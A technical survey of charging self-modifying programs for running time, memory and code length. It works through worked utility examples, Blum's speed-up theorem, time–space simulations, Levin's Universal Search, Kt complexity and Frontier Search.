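# Time and Space Penalties in Self-Modifying Programs

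## What it means to charge a program for time and memory

A self-modifying program is a computer program that can change its own code, including the code that chooses the changes. Since each change, or rewrite, can alter how the program looks for further rewrites, its author can predict little about what later versions will do or how much computing they will use. One proposal for keeping such a program in check is to charge it for running time, memory and code length, and to count a rewrite as an improvement only if its benefits outweigh those charges. The proposal has roots in the complexity theory of the 1960s and in Universal Search, Leonid Levin's method of testing all programs at once while giving the shorter ones more running time. Versions of it returned in the 2020s with language-model agents that edit their own code under a budget.

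Much self-modification does not improve the program. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) ranks code that only disguises itself lowest in his classification. Some computer viruses do this to get past detection software, changing their text but not their algorithm. The next level is self-improving software, such as a genetic algorithm that tunes its parameters against a measure of fitness. The highest is recursive self-improvement, a series of rewrites in which earlier ones make the program better at finding later ones. Yampolskiy called this purely theoretical at the time, but *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference version of the same survey, also credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with concrete algorithms for it, going back to a 1987 thesis. Presumably the two statements use different standards for how much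 improvement counts as recursive self-improvement.

A compiler that optimises programs for speed can also optimise itself, but this is not recursive self-improvement, because the faster compiler still applies the same list of optimisations. As an illustration, Yampolskiy supposes a gain of perhaps 20% from the first pass, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more. Similarly, a program that buys more memory of the type it already has can do more work but is no better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a sequence in which each program is an improved version of its predecessor, and conjectures that the sequence can continue only if the first program has a particular introspective architecture. Such a sequence could in principle continue forever with gains that shrink towards zero, so its existence alone would not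 show how much the program can improve.

### Penalties and caps

Running time is the number of elementary steps a program takes, or the number of seconds when measured on a real machine. Memory, which complexity theorists call space, is the storage the program uses while it runs. Program length is the size of the code, usually in bits. A program can be low on one of these measures and high on another. For example, a ten-line program may run for a century, and an enormous program that stores its answers in advance may reply at once.

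A penalty on time, memory or length is subtracted from the program's score, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. A cap is a fixed limit that applies however large the gain. Game theorists have tried both on idealised players. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces charging players for computation to Rubinstein, and only limiting their computation to Neyman, whose successors typically model players as machines with a fixed number of internal states. In the framework that charges, a player chooses a program, and the utility function (the rule that gives each outcome a number) depends on the payoff and on the program's "complexity", which can mean its running time, memory, number of states, or how hard it was to find.

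*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example in which a penalty works almost like a cap. A player has to determine whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer earns 10 points and "pass" earns 1, but a program that takes more than 2^20 steps, roughly a million, loses 10 points. A slow correct answer therefore nets 0 and a quick pass nets 1, so the million-step mark works as a deadline. If a correct answer earned 100 points, the slow program would net 90 and beat passing, whereas a true cap would stop it in both cases.

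In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define good design relative to the machine's limits. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Under this definition, a program gains nothing by leaving memory unused, whereas it would if memory use were penalized.

A designer could also penalize all self-modification, regardless of how much time or memory it uses. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) rejects this as unnecessary and notes that it would also discourage beneficial rewrites, such as those that reduce computation time and leave behaviour essentially unchanged. A penalty on time and memory use allows such rewrites.

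### What the charge can fall on

A self-modifying program uses time and memory to find a rewrite, test candidates, and run the rewritten program. A designer may penalize any or all of these uses, so a penalty on "running time" is ambiguous unless the designer specifies which ones it covers.

Testing takes time and memory because the program has to run a candidate, or reason about it, before adopting it. If a candidate takes 1,000 steps per input, a trial on twenty inputs takes 20,000 steps. A candidate that never halts would use up all the available time, so a program that tests candidates by running them needs a rule for when to stop a trial.

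Using the rewritten program takes time and memory on every later run, which can turn an apparent gain into a loss. PRODIGY, a problem-solving system of the 1980s, learned rules that shortened its searches, but it then had to check repeatedly whether each rule applied. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state that the cumulative benefits of such knowledge must outweigh the cumulative effort of testing whether it applies. Suppose a rule saves 100 steps when it applies, applies at one check in fifty, and takes 3 steps to check. It saves an average of 2 steps per check but uses 3, so learning the rule makes the program slower.

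Finding a rewrite includes generating candidates, comparing them and discarding the failures. This work is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) takes it into account. The paper describes the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine's axioms assign a computational cost to every hardware instruction, and its utility function covers the search for proofs along with everything else the machine does.

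Charging for the search is difficult because deciding which computations are worth the resources they use is also a computation. Russell and Subramanian observe that this higher-level decision is often harder than the problem it was meant to help solve.

### A score with two prices

The statistician I. J. Good described a kind of rationality in 1971, in words that Russell and Subramanian quote, as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". For a self-modifying program the simplest version is

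U = V − aT − bS

where V is the value of what the program achieves, T its running time in steps, S its memory in cells, and a and b the prices of a step and a cell. A third price could cover program length. *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* (2013) has a score of the same general form, which it calls comprehensive utility: the value of a decision minus the cost of the inference behind it. The program adopts a rewrite if the rewrite raises U. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) insists on a strict increase, since there is no point in going to the effort for no improvement.

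Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, since a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. The formula accounts for this with an exchange rate, which is the most of one resource that a program can use to save one unit of another without worsening its score. Here, saving one step is worth up to a/b extra cells. The formula doesn't determine a and b, so someone has to choose them.

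The hope is that a score with time and memory penalties will make a program favour efficient rewrites and eventually stop growing. Either result could occur without the other. A program could get more out of each step and still take more steps each year, or it could stop growing while wasting most of its memory.

Charging a program for running time can favor efficiency when the output stays the same. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which studies games with a charge for computation, notes that an agent whose utility depends on running time can prefer the faster of two programs with the same output. The agent can also prefer a faster program to one that gives a better output, so a charge can make programs faster but their answers worse. A charge can end a program's growth only if, at some size, the next unit of computation adds less utility than the charge for it takes away.

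### A lookup table

Suppose a program computes an answer in 1,000 steps with 10 cells of memory. A rewrite replaces the computation with a table of stored answers, so a run takes 10 steps and uses 5,000 cells. The answers are the same, and V does not change. Saving 990 steps adds 990a to U, and using 4,990 more cells subtracts 4,990b. The rewrite therefore raises U only if a/b exceeds 4,990/990, or about 5.04.

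At 1 point per step and 0.1 per cell, the exchange rate is 10 and U rises by 491. At 0.25 per cell, the rate is 4 and U falls by 257.5. The two programs are the same in both cases, so the exchange rate alone determines which one counts as efficient.

The result also depends on how the designer measures S. If the designer charges for every cell at each step the program holds it, the old version uses 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 cell-steps and the new one uses 5,000 × 10 = 50,000, so the rewrite needs an exchange rate above 40.4 instead of 5.04. If the rewrite instead puts the table into the program's own text and S counts only working storage, S barely changes. Unless the designer also charges for program length, the table's 5,000 cells then go uncharged and the rewrite passes at almost any exchange rate.

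### A costly search

Finding that rewrite also takes steps. If the search takes 50,000 steps and we ignore memory, a rewrite that saves 990 steps a run makes up for the search after 51 runs, when the total saving reaches 50,490 steps. If the search had only an even chance of success, the expected saving would be 495 steps a run, and breaking even would take 102 runs.

Whether the search is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the horizon, the number of runs that count. Over 1,000 runs, the same saving would justify a search of up to 990,000 steps, and a long enough horizon justifies almost any search that leads to a lasting gain. Raising the penalty per step, a, does not change this, because the search adds a penalty of 50,000a, each later run saves 990a, and a cancels out.

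Some ordinary software makes this calculation while it runs. *Adaptive Optimization System*, a chapter in the guide to Jikes RVM, a system for running Java programs, describes a controller that samples which methods (the routines of a Java program) take up the most time. It recompiles a method when the predicted time saved exceeds the time needed to compile it. The program's remaining running time is unknown, so the controller uses the time it has already run as the estimate. If a method has used 10 seconds so far, the controller predicts that it will use another 10. If optimised code would run twice as fast, recompiling would save 5 seconds, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than that. One odd result is that the acceptable compilation time increases the longer the program runs. The controller counts only processor time, although the guide mentions that it could also consider memory footprint.

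Discounting makes later savings count for less. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives each time step a constant fraction of the previous step's weight. If we discount runs in the same way, with a fraction of 0.98, the total savings are worth 990/(1 − 0.98) = 49,500 steps, slightly fewer than the search takes, so the program never starts it. At 0.99 the savings are worth 99,000 steps, so the program searches. A finite lifetime also limits the savings, but the program may be able to extend it. Schmidhuber has his machine add up expected reward until the end of its life, and notes that the sum allows for actions that extend that life. A longer life would allow more runs, and their savings could justify a longer search.

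### Where growth stops

Let c be the number of units of computation a program uses, with a penalty of 0.1 points per unit. Suppose first that value grows as 100 log2(c), so that each doubling of computation adds 100 points. One more unit then adds about 100/(c ln 2) points, which falls as c rises. This gain equals the penalty at c = 1,000/ln 2, or about 1,443. The program's net score there is about 905 points, and any further computation lowers it.

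*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the corresponding rule for reasoning, which is to choose computations by the reward they lead to minus a penalty for running them, and to stop when none has positive value. Halpern and colleagues apply the same logic to a player who must guess a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals and pays a small fee to read each one. Eventually the next signal costs more than the player can expect to gain from it, so the player stops reading and guesses from the early signals, whatever the later ones contain.

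Suppose instead that value grows as 0.2c. Each unit of computation then adds 0.2 in value and incurs a penalty of 0.1, whatever the program's size, so the program never stops growing. If the penalty rises to 0.3, it exceeds the value of every unit, and the best amount of computation is zero. When value is linear, the penalty therefore either fails to restrain the program or shuts it down, and cannot keep it at a moderate size.

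Whether growth ends depends on the shape of the value curve, which a rewrite can change. If the program with the logarithmic curve finds a rewrite that makes each doubling worth 200 points instead of 100, its stopping point moves from about 1,443 units to 2,885, as it would if the designer halved the price. Each further rewrite of this kind would double the stopping point again, even with the price fixed at 0.1.

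## Problems that have no fastest program: theorems from the 1960s to 2025

Complexity theorists found in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, so for those problems a further rewrite could always reduce a penalty on running time. They also found that a machine can often lower its step count without doing less work. Later theorems address how long the faster programs must be, and how much time a program can save by using more memory, or memory by using more time.

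### Fewer steps, each doing more

Most of these theorems are about Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a finite table of rules and read and write one symbol at a time on a tape divided into cells. Some have several tapes. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the linear speed-up theorem. If a machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of n symbols, then for any constant c another machine solves it in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps. For example, if the first machine takes n² steps, n is 1,000 and c is 10, the number of steps falls from 1,000,000 to at most 102,003.

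The new machine does this by packing several old symbols into one cell and handling them together. Packing ten binary symbols into a cell requires an alphabet of 1,024 symbols and a correspondingly larger table of rules. With a penalty of 1 point per step, the rewrite above gains almost 900,000 points, although it solves the problem the same way. A penalty on program length would reflect the larger table, and a penalty on running time in seconds would reflect any slowing of the individual steps.

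Bird (1974) found a similar dependence on what the designer counts as one step in register machines, which hold whole numbers in numbered registers. If the only instructions are to copy a number, add or subtract one, set a register to zero and test for zero, every program can be rewritten to run faster by any constant factor. This is no longer true if the machine can also add or subtract the contents of two registers in a single step.

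### Blum's speed-up theorem

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 is about much larger savings, which come from changing the method. Choose any computable function r, however fast it grows. There is then a computable function f such that, for every program i that computes f, there is another program j that computes f and satisfies

r(cost of j on x) ≤ cost of i on x

for all but finitely many inputs x. The choice of r comes first and f depends on it, so the theorem does not apply to every problem.

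The cost can be time, memory or any other measure that meets the two conditions set out in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (Hartmanis and Hopcroft, 1971). A program's cost on an input must be defined exactly when the program halts on it, and there must be a mechanical way to check whether the cost equals a given number. Program length fails the first condition, since a program that never halts still has a length. The theorem therefore does not establish how long the faster programs are.

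Let r(x) be 2^x. Then for every program that computes f, there is another whose cost is at most the base-2 logarithm of the first program's cost on all large enough inputs. The same is true of the second program, so the chain of faster programs never ends. If the first program takes 2^65,536 steps on some large input, the second might take 65,536 and the third 16. The cost on any single input can't keep falling forever, because costs are whole numbers. Each program in the chain therefore beats its predecessor only on inputs above some threshold, and the thresholds rise without limit.

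Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate the theorem with two computers, one extremely fast and one that performs a single operation every hundred years. If a function has a large enough speed-up, then for any program that computes it on the fast computer, another program computes it sooner on the slow computer, provided the input is large enough.

### Why there is no fastest program

Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove the theorem first for memory, because a machine can reuse the same cells for successive calculations. They number all machines and define a rapidly growing limit h, with h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1. For r(x) = 2^x, the first four values are 1, 3, 9 and 513, and the fifth has 155 digits.

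They then define f one input at a time. At input n, they look for the first machine i < n that uses fewer than h(n − i) cells and has not been crossed off. If there is one, they set f(n) to its output plus one and cross it off. Otherwise, f(n) is 0.

Any machine that stays under its limit on infinitely many inputs is eventually crossed off, so it gives a wrong answer on some input. So if machine i computes f, it must use at least h(n − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs. This bound is weaker for machines further down the list, so they could compute f with fewer cells.

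For any k, some machine computes f within h(n − k) cells. Every machine among the first k on the list that will ever be crossed off is gone by some input v. The new machine stores the answers for inputs below v in a table. From v onward, it can ignore the first k machines and simulate only later ones, which have lower limits. Choosing k = i + 1 gives a machine that beats machine i by the required margin. Moving one place down the sequence h can reduce the limit from a 155-digit number of cells to 513.

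### Finding the faster program

The proof gives no way to compute v. Some of the first k machines are never crossed off, and since there is no general way to tell which, nobody can know that the last crossing-off has happened. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, remarks that people new to the proof tend to miss this and think it shows how to construct the faster program.

Blum had shown in 1967 that, for a sufficiently large r, no mechanical procedure can list programs for f so that every program for f has an r-faster one on the list. Hartmanis and Hopcroft explain why. A single program could try all the listed programs in turn, gradually increasing the memory they may use, and stop when one finishes. It would use about as little memory as any program on the list, so none of them could improve on it by a large factor.

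Blum wrongly inferred from this that no mechanical method could produce the faster programs. Applying a method repeatedly to one starting program gives only one chain, and a program outside the chain might be faster than everything in it. In *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971), Blum acknowledged the mistake and proved the stronger claim. As van Emde Boas states it, if r is sufficiently large and f is defined on every input, no computable procedure turns every program for f into an r-faster program for f. Hartmanis and Hopcroft note that a mechanical method does exist for the smaller gain of saving a constant factor in tape.

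The answer also changes if the program may make mistakes. Blum proved that when large speed-ups exist, a mechanical method can find faster programs that are wrong on finitely many inputs. The new program searches for a faster one while it runs and makes only finitely many errors before the search succeeds. If rare errors don't count against it, a self-modifying program could therefore be rewarded for rewrites that would be rejected under stricter scoring.

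### How long the faster program must be

Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, proved that for some functions, a much more efficient program has to be much longer, by an amount that no computable function of the original program's size can bound. In van Emde Boas's more exact statement, "much more efficient" means that for all but finitely many x, the new program uses no more resources on input x + 1 than the original uses on x.

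This is not true of every function with a speed-up. Van Emde Boas points out that, for the kind of function in Blum's theorem, the faster program can replace the table with a count of how many of the first k machines will ever be crossed off. That number lies between 0 and k, so the faster program is one of k + 1 candidates of known size. Nobody can tell which one is right, but each of the others is wrong on at most k inputs.

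The short version stays slow until it has crossed off all those machines itself, which happens at some unknown input. The version with a table is fast almost everywhere, but its length is unpredictable. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that this conflict is unavoidable when r is large enough. For a function with r-speed-up, no computable bound holds for both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it fails to be r-faster.

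### What the theorems imply for a score

Suppose a self-modifying program computes one of Blum's functions correctly. Every correct version receives the same value, so the versions differ only in their penalties. If the designer penalizes only time, and prefers whichever version is faster on all but finitely many inputs, every version has a better one. Changing the penalty per step doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the versions the same.

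Rewriting for speed must end if the set of test inputs is finite. A program that takes a million steps on the whole set can reduce that total fewer than a million times. But a designer might average over infinitely many inputs, giving each less weight than the one before, and then ever smaller gains could continue forever.

A penalty on length prevents a program from improving itself forever. Suppose the program can earn at most 1,000 points before the penalty, loses 0.5 points for each bit of code, and currently scores 400 after the penalty. A version that scores more than 400 must lose less than 600 points for its length, so it has fewer than 1,200 bits. There are fewer than 2^1,200 such programs, so the program can improve itself only finitely many times. The argument works for any length penalty that grows without bound, however slowly, but fails for one that levels off at, say, 100 points.

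The length penalty must also be part of a single overall score. If the designer compares versions input by input, the penalty for extra code stays fixed, while the time the longer version saves can grow with input size until it exceeds any fixed penalty.

All this assumes that the program finds the faster versions. By Blum's 1971 theorem, no search method can do so from every starting point. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2001) discusses both Blum's speed-up and Levin's search.

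### Artificial functions and ordinary ones

Blum's functions are artificial, and the speedups may begin only at enormous inputs. Van Emde Boas mentions the objection that a program that is faster only beyond 10^1000 is worthless in practice. Hartmanis and Hopcroft observe that people usually want a function's value on a particular input or a finite range. They also show that many functions cannot be sped up by a large factor. For example, sorting x numbers in about x log x steps is optimal apart from modest overheads, so a program penalized for time would soon have no large improvements left to make.

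A weaker kind of speed-up, on infinitely many inputs but not almost all of them, is easier to find. Van Emde Boas reports an example from Hartmanis. Let A be the set of strings x#w on which machine number x either exceeds a certain memory limit or answers no. Suppose machine y correctly decides which strings are in A. If it answered no within the limit on a string beginning with y#, that string would be in A, and if it answered yes within the limit, the string would not be in A. Either answer would be wrong, so machine y must exceed the limit on every such string, and every such string is therefore in A.

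The program can therefore be rewritten to answer yes if the input begins with y# and to run the old program otherwise. The new program has its own number, so it can be rewritten in the same way, and this can be repeated without end. These speed-ups, unlike those in Blum's theorem, are easy to produce mechanically.

Larry Stockmeyer's work extends the effect beyond a contrived set to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The problem is to decide whether there is a string that an expression does not match, when expressions may include an operator for repeating a part twice. Any program that solves this problem uses exponential memory on infinitely many inputs that another program can handle with only logarithmic memory.

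Each of Hartmanis's rewrites adds a special case. If the program stores a copy of its old code for the comparison, its length roughly doubles each time, and ten rewrites turn 1,000 bits into about a million. A random string begins with a given 1,000-bit sequence with probability 2^−1000. If the memory limit is the square of the input's length, a program within that limit can save at most 4,000,000 cells on a 2,000-bit input. The average saving is so small that even a tiny penalty per bit of code outweighs it. But with an exponential memory limit, the savings can be large enough to make up for their rarity.

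### Using less memory by taking more time

A program can save time by storing results in a lookup table, or save memory by recomputing them. John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that any multitape computation of t steps can run in about t/log t cells. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, lowered this to about √(t log t), although many people had believed for decades that no saving of this kind was possible.

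If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, both formulas give about 100 cells for a 1,000-step computation. For 2^40 steps (about 1.1 trillion), the older formula gives 27.5 billion cells and the new one gives 6.6 million.

Williams divides the t-step computation into blocks of B steps. A tape head can move at most B cells during a block, so each block depends on only a few stretches of tape from earlier blocks, each about B cells long. To compute the last block, the simulation computes the blocks it depends on, which in turn requires the blocks those depend on, and so on through a tree of up to about t/B levels. If the simulation stored B cells at each level, it would use about t cells in all and save no space.

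In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz published an algorithm that avoids this. It reuses the same B cells at every level and adds only about log B bits per level. The total is about B + (t/B) log B, and setting B = √(t log t) keeps both terms small.

The simulation is extremely slow. The Cook–Mertz algorithm replaces the calculation in each block with a polynomial that agrees with it, and computing one value of that polynomial takes time exponential in B. For 1,000 steps, B is about 100, so one value takes roughly 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, steps. The memory saving is at most about 900 cells. If both time and memory were penalized, the rewrite would lower the total penalty only if the penalty per cell were more than 10^27 times the penalty per step. If only memory were penalized, the rewrite would lower the total however small the penalty per cell.

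The older simulation is also slow. Buss and Regan, in *Simultaneous Bounds on Time and Space*, give its running time as exponential in t/log t and list as an open question whether a faster simulation could use the same amount of memory. Williams doesn't know how to extend his result to ordinary computers that can jump to any memory address, except where a program's pattern of memory use is easy to compute in advance.

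### Applying a speed-up to itself

Williams asks whether his simulation could be applied to its own parts to save still more memory. If repeated application could simulate t steps in t^ε memory cells for every ε above 0, it would prove that some problems solvable in polynomial memory need more than polynomial time, which is a major open question. The simulation does not apply directly to its parts because each one has to compute values of a polynomial as well as simulate a block.

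Jonathan Buss of the University of Waterloo and Kenneth Regan of the University at Buffalo consider self-application in the other direction, where a program uses more memory to save time. In an undated manuscript, they assume that some machine S can shorten any computation of a certain length that uses memory proportional to the size of its input, by using more memory. Nobody has shown that such a machine exists. They ask what would follow if it did and could also speed up its own computations.

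S's computation is shorter than the original but uses more memory, so the assumption no longer covers it and S cannot simply be run on itself. Buss and Regan treat the new computation as one with a longer input, so that its memory is again proportional to the input's length. Their algorithm receives its own code as part of the input. At each level it writes a description of itself working on the current problem, raises the memory limit, and reduces the number of steps left to simulate. The overhead of simulation uses up part of the gain at each level.

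Buss and Regan also prove that if every function computable in n log n steps and n cells is computable in time and memory proportional to n, then every problem solvable in n cells is solvable in about 2^(n/2) steps, the square root of the usual 2^n. They fix the alphabet, so the speed-up cannot come from packing more symbols into each cell. However, they suspect that some functions computable in n cells require very long computations.

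Suppose each level halves the time and doubles the memory, ignoring overhead. After 17 levels, a computation that originally took 2^40 steps and 40 cells would take about 8.4 million steps and 5.2 million cells. An eighteenth level would use more cells than steps, so the process would stop there.

A charge on memory can stop the process sooner. At 1 point per step and 100 per cell, the fourteenth level saves 67.1 million points in time and adds 32.8 million in memory, so it is worthwhile. The fifteenth saves 33.6 million and adds 65.5 million, so the program would stop at the fourteenth. If the designer instead charges for every cell at each step, the memory charge is the same at every level, because each level takes half as many steps and uses twice as many cells as the one before. The charge would then not help stop the process.

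## Universal Search and its prices for length, time and memory

Blum's theorem rules out a fastest program for some functions. But for problems whose answers are easy to check, one search procedure can come within a constant factor of the time that any given program takes. Factoring a large number is one such problem, because proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them. Levin (1973) announced this procedure, Universal Search, in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. *The Levin Translation* (2024), a blog post about the Russian original, remarks that Russian papers of the time famously had no proofs. Levin later recalled that he started from the work of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, who had used a universal computer to define how much information a string contains.

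### Dividing time among all programs

The searcher starts with a bias, which is a probability P(q) for every program q. The usual choice is P(q) = 2^−l(q), where l(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. The code for writing programs must be one in which no program is the beginning of another. This ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1. The search then has three steps:

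1. Set a time limit T of 1 step.
2. Run every program q for at most P(q)T steps, including the time it takes to check the answer.
3. Stop if an answer is correct. Otherwise, double T and go back to step 2.

When T reaches 2^20, or 1,048,576, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 14-bit program gets 64. A program longer than 20 bits does not run in that round.

In any one round, P(q)T caps the running time of program q. Over the whole search, the cap only delays programs, because it keeps doubling until each one has as much time as it needs. Long or slow programs finish in later rounds.

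The limit covers both running a program and checking its answer. Schmidhuber notes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that this automatically penalizes answers that are hard to verify. Suppose two programs are each 10 bits long. The first finds an answer in 100 steps, but checking it takes 10,000. The second takes 5,000 steps, and checking its answer takes 100. The second program finishes one round earlier. The method is of little use when checking is as hard as solving. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two matrices. As far as he knew, checking a product took at least as long as computing it by a fast method, and Universal Search would have to check many products.

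### The slowdown factor

Suppose a program p solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round where P(p)T is at least t, which means T is at least t/P(p). A round with limit T takes at most T steps because the programs' shares add up to at most 1. If t/P(p) were known in advance, a single round with T = t/P(p) would solve the problem within t/P(p) steps.

Solomonoff (1979), in *LevinSearch79*, gives this derivation and says that doubling the limit from a low starting point at most doubles the total. The worst-case bound is higher, 4t/P(p), because the last limit can overshoot t/P(p) by a factor of 2 and the earlier rounds together can take almost as long as the last one.

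The slowdown is therefore about 1/P(p), or 2^l for a program of l bits. It depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so if p takes n² steps on inputs of size n, the search takes a constant times n². The searcher doesn't have to know which program is best, since the bound holds for all of them.

The constant can be large enough to make the search impractical. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber say that for some problems the fastest program is unlikely to be shorter than 50 bits, about the length of six characters of text. A 50-bit program gives a slowdown of 2^50, or about 10^15. If the program takes one second by itself, the search could take 36 million years.

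Solomonoff was more hopeful because he expected to choose the bias well. He planned to give a machine a sequence of problems in which each solution was only about 10 bits away from earlier ones. He thought the resulting slowdown, a factor of about 1,000, would not make the search very long.

### One bit for each doubling of time

Levin complexity, or Kt, combines length and time in the way that Universal Search does. For a string x, it is the lowest value of

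l(p) + log2 t(p)

over all programs p that output x, where t(p) is the running time. According to Allender, Levin developed Kt in the early 1970s but did not publish a formal definition until 1984. One bit of length is worth a doubling of time. As Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, point out, a program finishes by the round with limit 2^i exactly when its score is at most i.

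Suppose one program has 10 bits and takes 1,000 steps, and another has 14 bits and takes 50 steps. The first scores 10 + 9.97 = 19.97 and the second scores 14 + 5.64 = 19.64, so the longer program has the lower, and so better, score. Its four extra bits add as much to its score as a 16-fold increase in running time would, but it is 20 times as fast.

Universal Search could still return the shorter program. Both programs score between 19 and 20, so both finish in the round with T = 2^20, and the searcher returns whichever it runs first. The method guarantees only that the returned program's score is within one bit of the lowest.

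Each extra step adds less to Kt the longer a program runs. Going from 50 steps to 100 adds one bit, and so does going from 50 million to 100 million. The score U = V − aT − bS from the start of this report instead subtracts the same amount, a, for every step. Kt also has no term for value, because a program either produces x or doesn't.

The lookup table in the earlier example cut a run from 1,000 steps to 10. This saving reduces Kt by log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the rewrite lowers Kt overall only if it adds no more than six bits to the code. Storing 5,000 answers in the program's text would normally take thousands of bits. The rewrite therefore raises Kt, although it avoided a penalty based on working memory alone.

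### Using time to save memory

Universal Search as described above runs one program at a time and restarts each program in every round. A searcher could instead run all the programs in parallel. In the simplest schedule, program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. This avoids repeating work, but the searcher has to store the state of every unfinished program.

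If a searcher keeps 8,000 unfinished programs in memory and each holds 100 cells, they take up 800,000 cells. If it instead runs them one at a time and wipes the memory after each, it needs only 100 cells, plus a little more to keep track of its place. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber adds that storing everything can slow the search, because a Turing machine may have to move its heads across long stretches of tape to get from one program's data to another's.

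Restarting adds little time because T doubles each round. If the last limit is 1,024, all the rounds together take at most 2,047 steps. If the searcher raised the limit by one step at a time instead, reaching 1,000 could take 500,500 steps. Restarting therefore saves memory and multiplies the running time by only a small constant, while Williams's simulation takes exponentially longer.

In *Zooming Cautiously*, Orseau, Lelis and Lattimore (2019) study a similar trade-off between time and memory when searching a tree of possible moves. The older method IDA* saves memory by restarting with higher limits, but in the worst case it explores quadratically more positions in total than in its last round. The paper's two algorithms also use little memory, and under mild assumptions they explore only a logarithmic factor more positions than A*, a standard method that needs more memory.

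Schmidhuber gives an example of dividing time between two search methods when the designer doesn't know which suits the problem. Depth-first search follows one line of moves to its end before trying another, so it stores little more than the current line. Breadth-first search examines all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on. It is often the better choice, but it may need so much memory that the computer has to use its disk, which can slow the search by a factor of 10,000 or more. Giving each method half the time takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone, apart from a small overhead. This doesn't save memory, because the breadth-first search still stores all its positions.

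Schaul and Schmidhuber tested a similar division of time on 100 logical formulas, half of them unsatisfiable (false for every assignment of true and false to their variables). One solver was fast on satisfiable formulas but never halted on unsatisfiable ones. The other handled both kinds but was slower. They gave a third of the time to the slower solver, a third to one run of the fast solver, and a third to more runs of the fast solver with different random seeds. Because each solver gets at least a third of the time, the combination takes at most three times as long as the better solver for a given formula.

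Dividing time also reduces the delay from unlucky runs. Suppose a randomized algorithm takes 1 second on half its runs and 1,000 seconds on the other half, an average of about 500 seconds. If the searcher gives half the time to one random seed, a quarter to the next, and so on, the average falls to about 12 seconds.

### Memory has no price in Kt

Two programs with the same length and running time have the same Kt score even if one uses 10 memory cells and the other 1,000. The time penalty limits memory use loosely, since a one-tape machine cannot write to more cells than it takes steps. If a program fills a table in its working memory, the steps it takes to fill the table raise its score, but keeping the table does not.

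Complexity theorists also have a measure called KS, which adds memory use, instead of the logarithm of time, to program length. Each memory cell counts as much as a bit of code, so the 1,000-cell program would score 990 points worse than the 10-cell one. Running time doesn't affect the score, so a slow program that reuses a few cells can score very well.

### Which penalties allow a search to succeed

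Kt is only one way to trade length against time. A designer who will run the finished program many times may accept a longer program to save time, while someone compressing a file may care more about length. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues propose a method that works with many different penalties. They suggest taking a root of the length before adding log2 of the time when the program will be run many times, and raising the length to a power when the goal is compression. With the square root, the 14-bit program above has the lower total, 9.4 against 13.1 for the 10-bit one, while squaring the length gives the 10-bit program the lower total, 110 against 202.

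Frontier Search numbers all programs and assigns a penalty to each step of each program. It keeps a list of the next step of every program it has started, plus the first step of one new program. It runs the step with the lowest penalty, updates the list, and repeats until a program solves the problem. Sun and colleagues compare this to pouring water into a landscape whose height at each point is the penalty, so the water covers the low ground first.

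The search must reach every step of every program in finite time, or it could miss the only solution. A penalty guarantees this if it rises without limit both along the list of programs and as each program runs. To also guarantee finding the solution with the lowest penalty, the penalty must never fall as a program runs, and a program's first step must never have a lower penalty than the first step of a program earlier on the list.

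Sun and colleagues give two penalties that fail. Write i for the program's number and t for the step.

With the penalty t − 1/i, the first step of any program has a penalty below 1, while even program 1's second step has a penalty of exactly 1. There is always another new program to start, so the search runs every program for one step and never reaches a second. Moving down the list adds less than 1 to the penalty in total, so it never outweighs the 1 added by an extra step.

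With the penalty i − 1/t, the time term levels off, so every step of program 1 has a penalty below 1, while the first step of program 2 has a penalty of 1. The search therefore runs program 1 forever, unless that program halts. A penalty on length alone has the same effect, because it doesn't increase as a program runs and so never makes the search switch to another program.

Even penalties that work can lead to very different search times. The table shows roughly how many steps Frontier Search takes in total if the solution is program 10 and that program takes either 1,000 or a million steps.

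| Penalty for step t of program i | Growth of search time | Program takes 1,000 steps | Program takes 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^i × t | linear | 1.02 million | 1.02 billion |
| i × t | t log t | 94,000 | 163 million |
| t × (i + t) | at least t² | 7.1 million | 14 trillion |

The third penalty is the harshest on slow programs, but it also makes the search take the longest. Before the search runs the millionth step of program 10, it runs an enormous number of other programs for a few steps each. Raising the penalty on a rewrite's running time can therefore lengthen the search for it.

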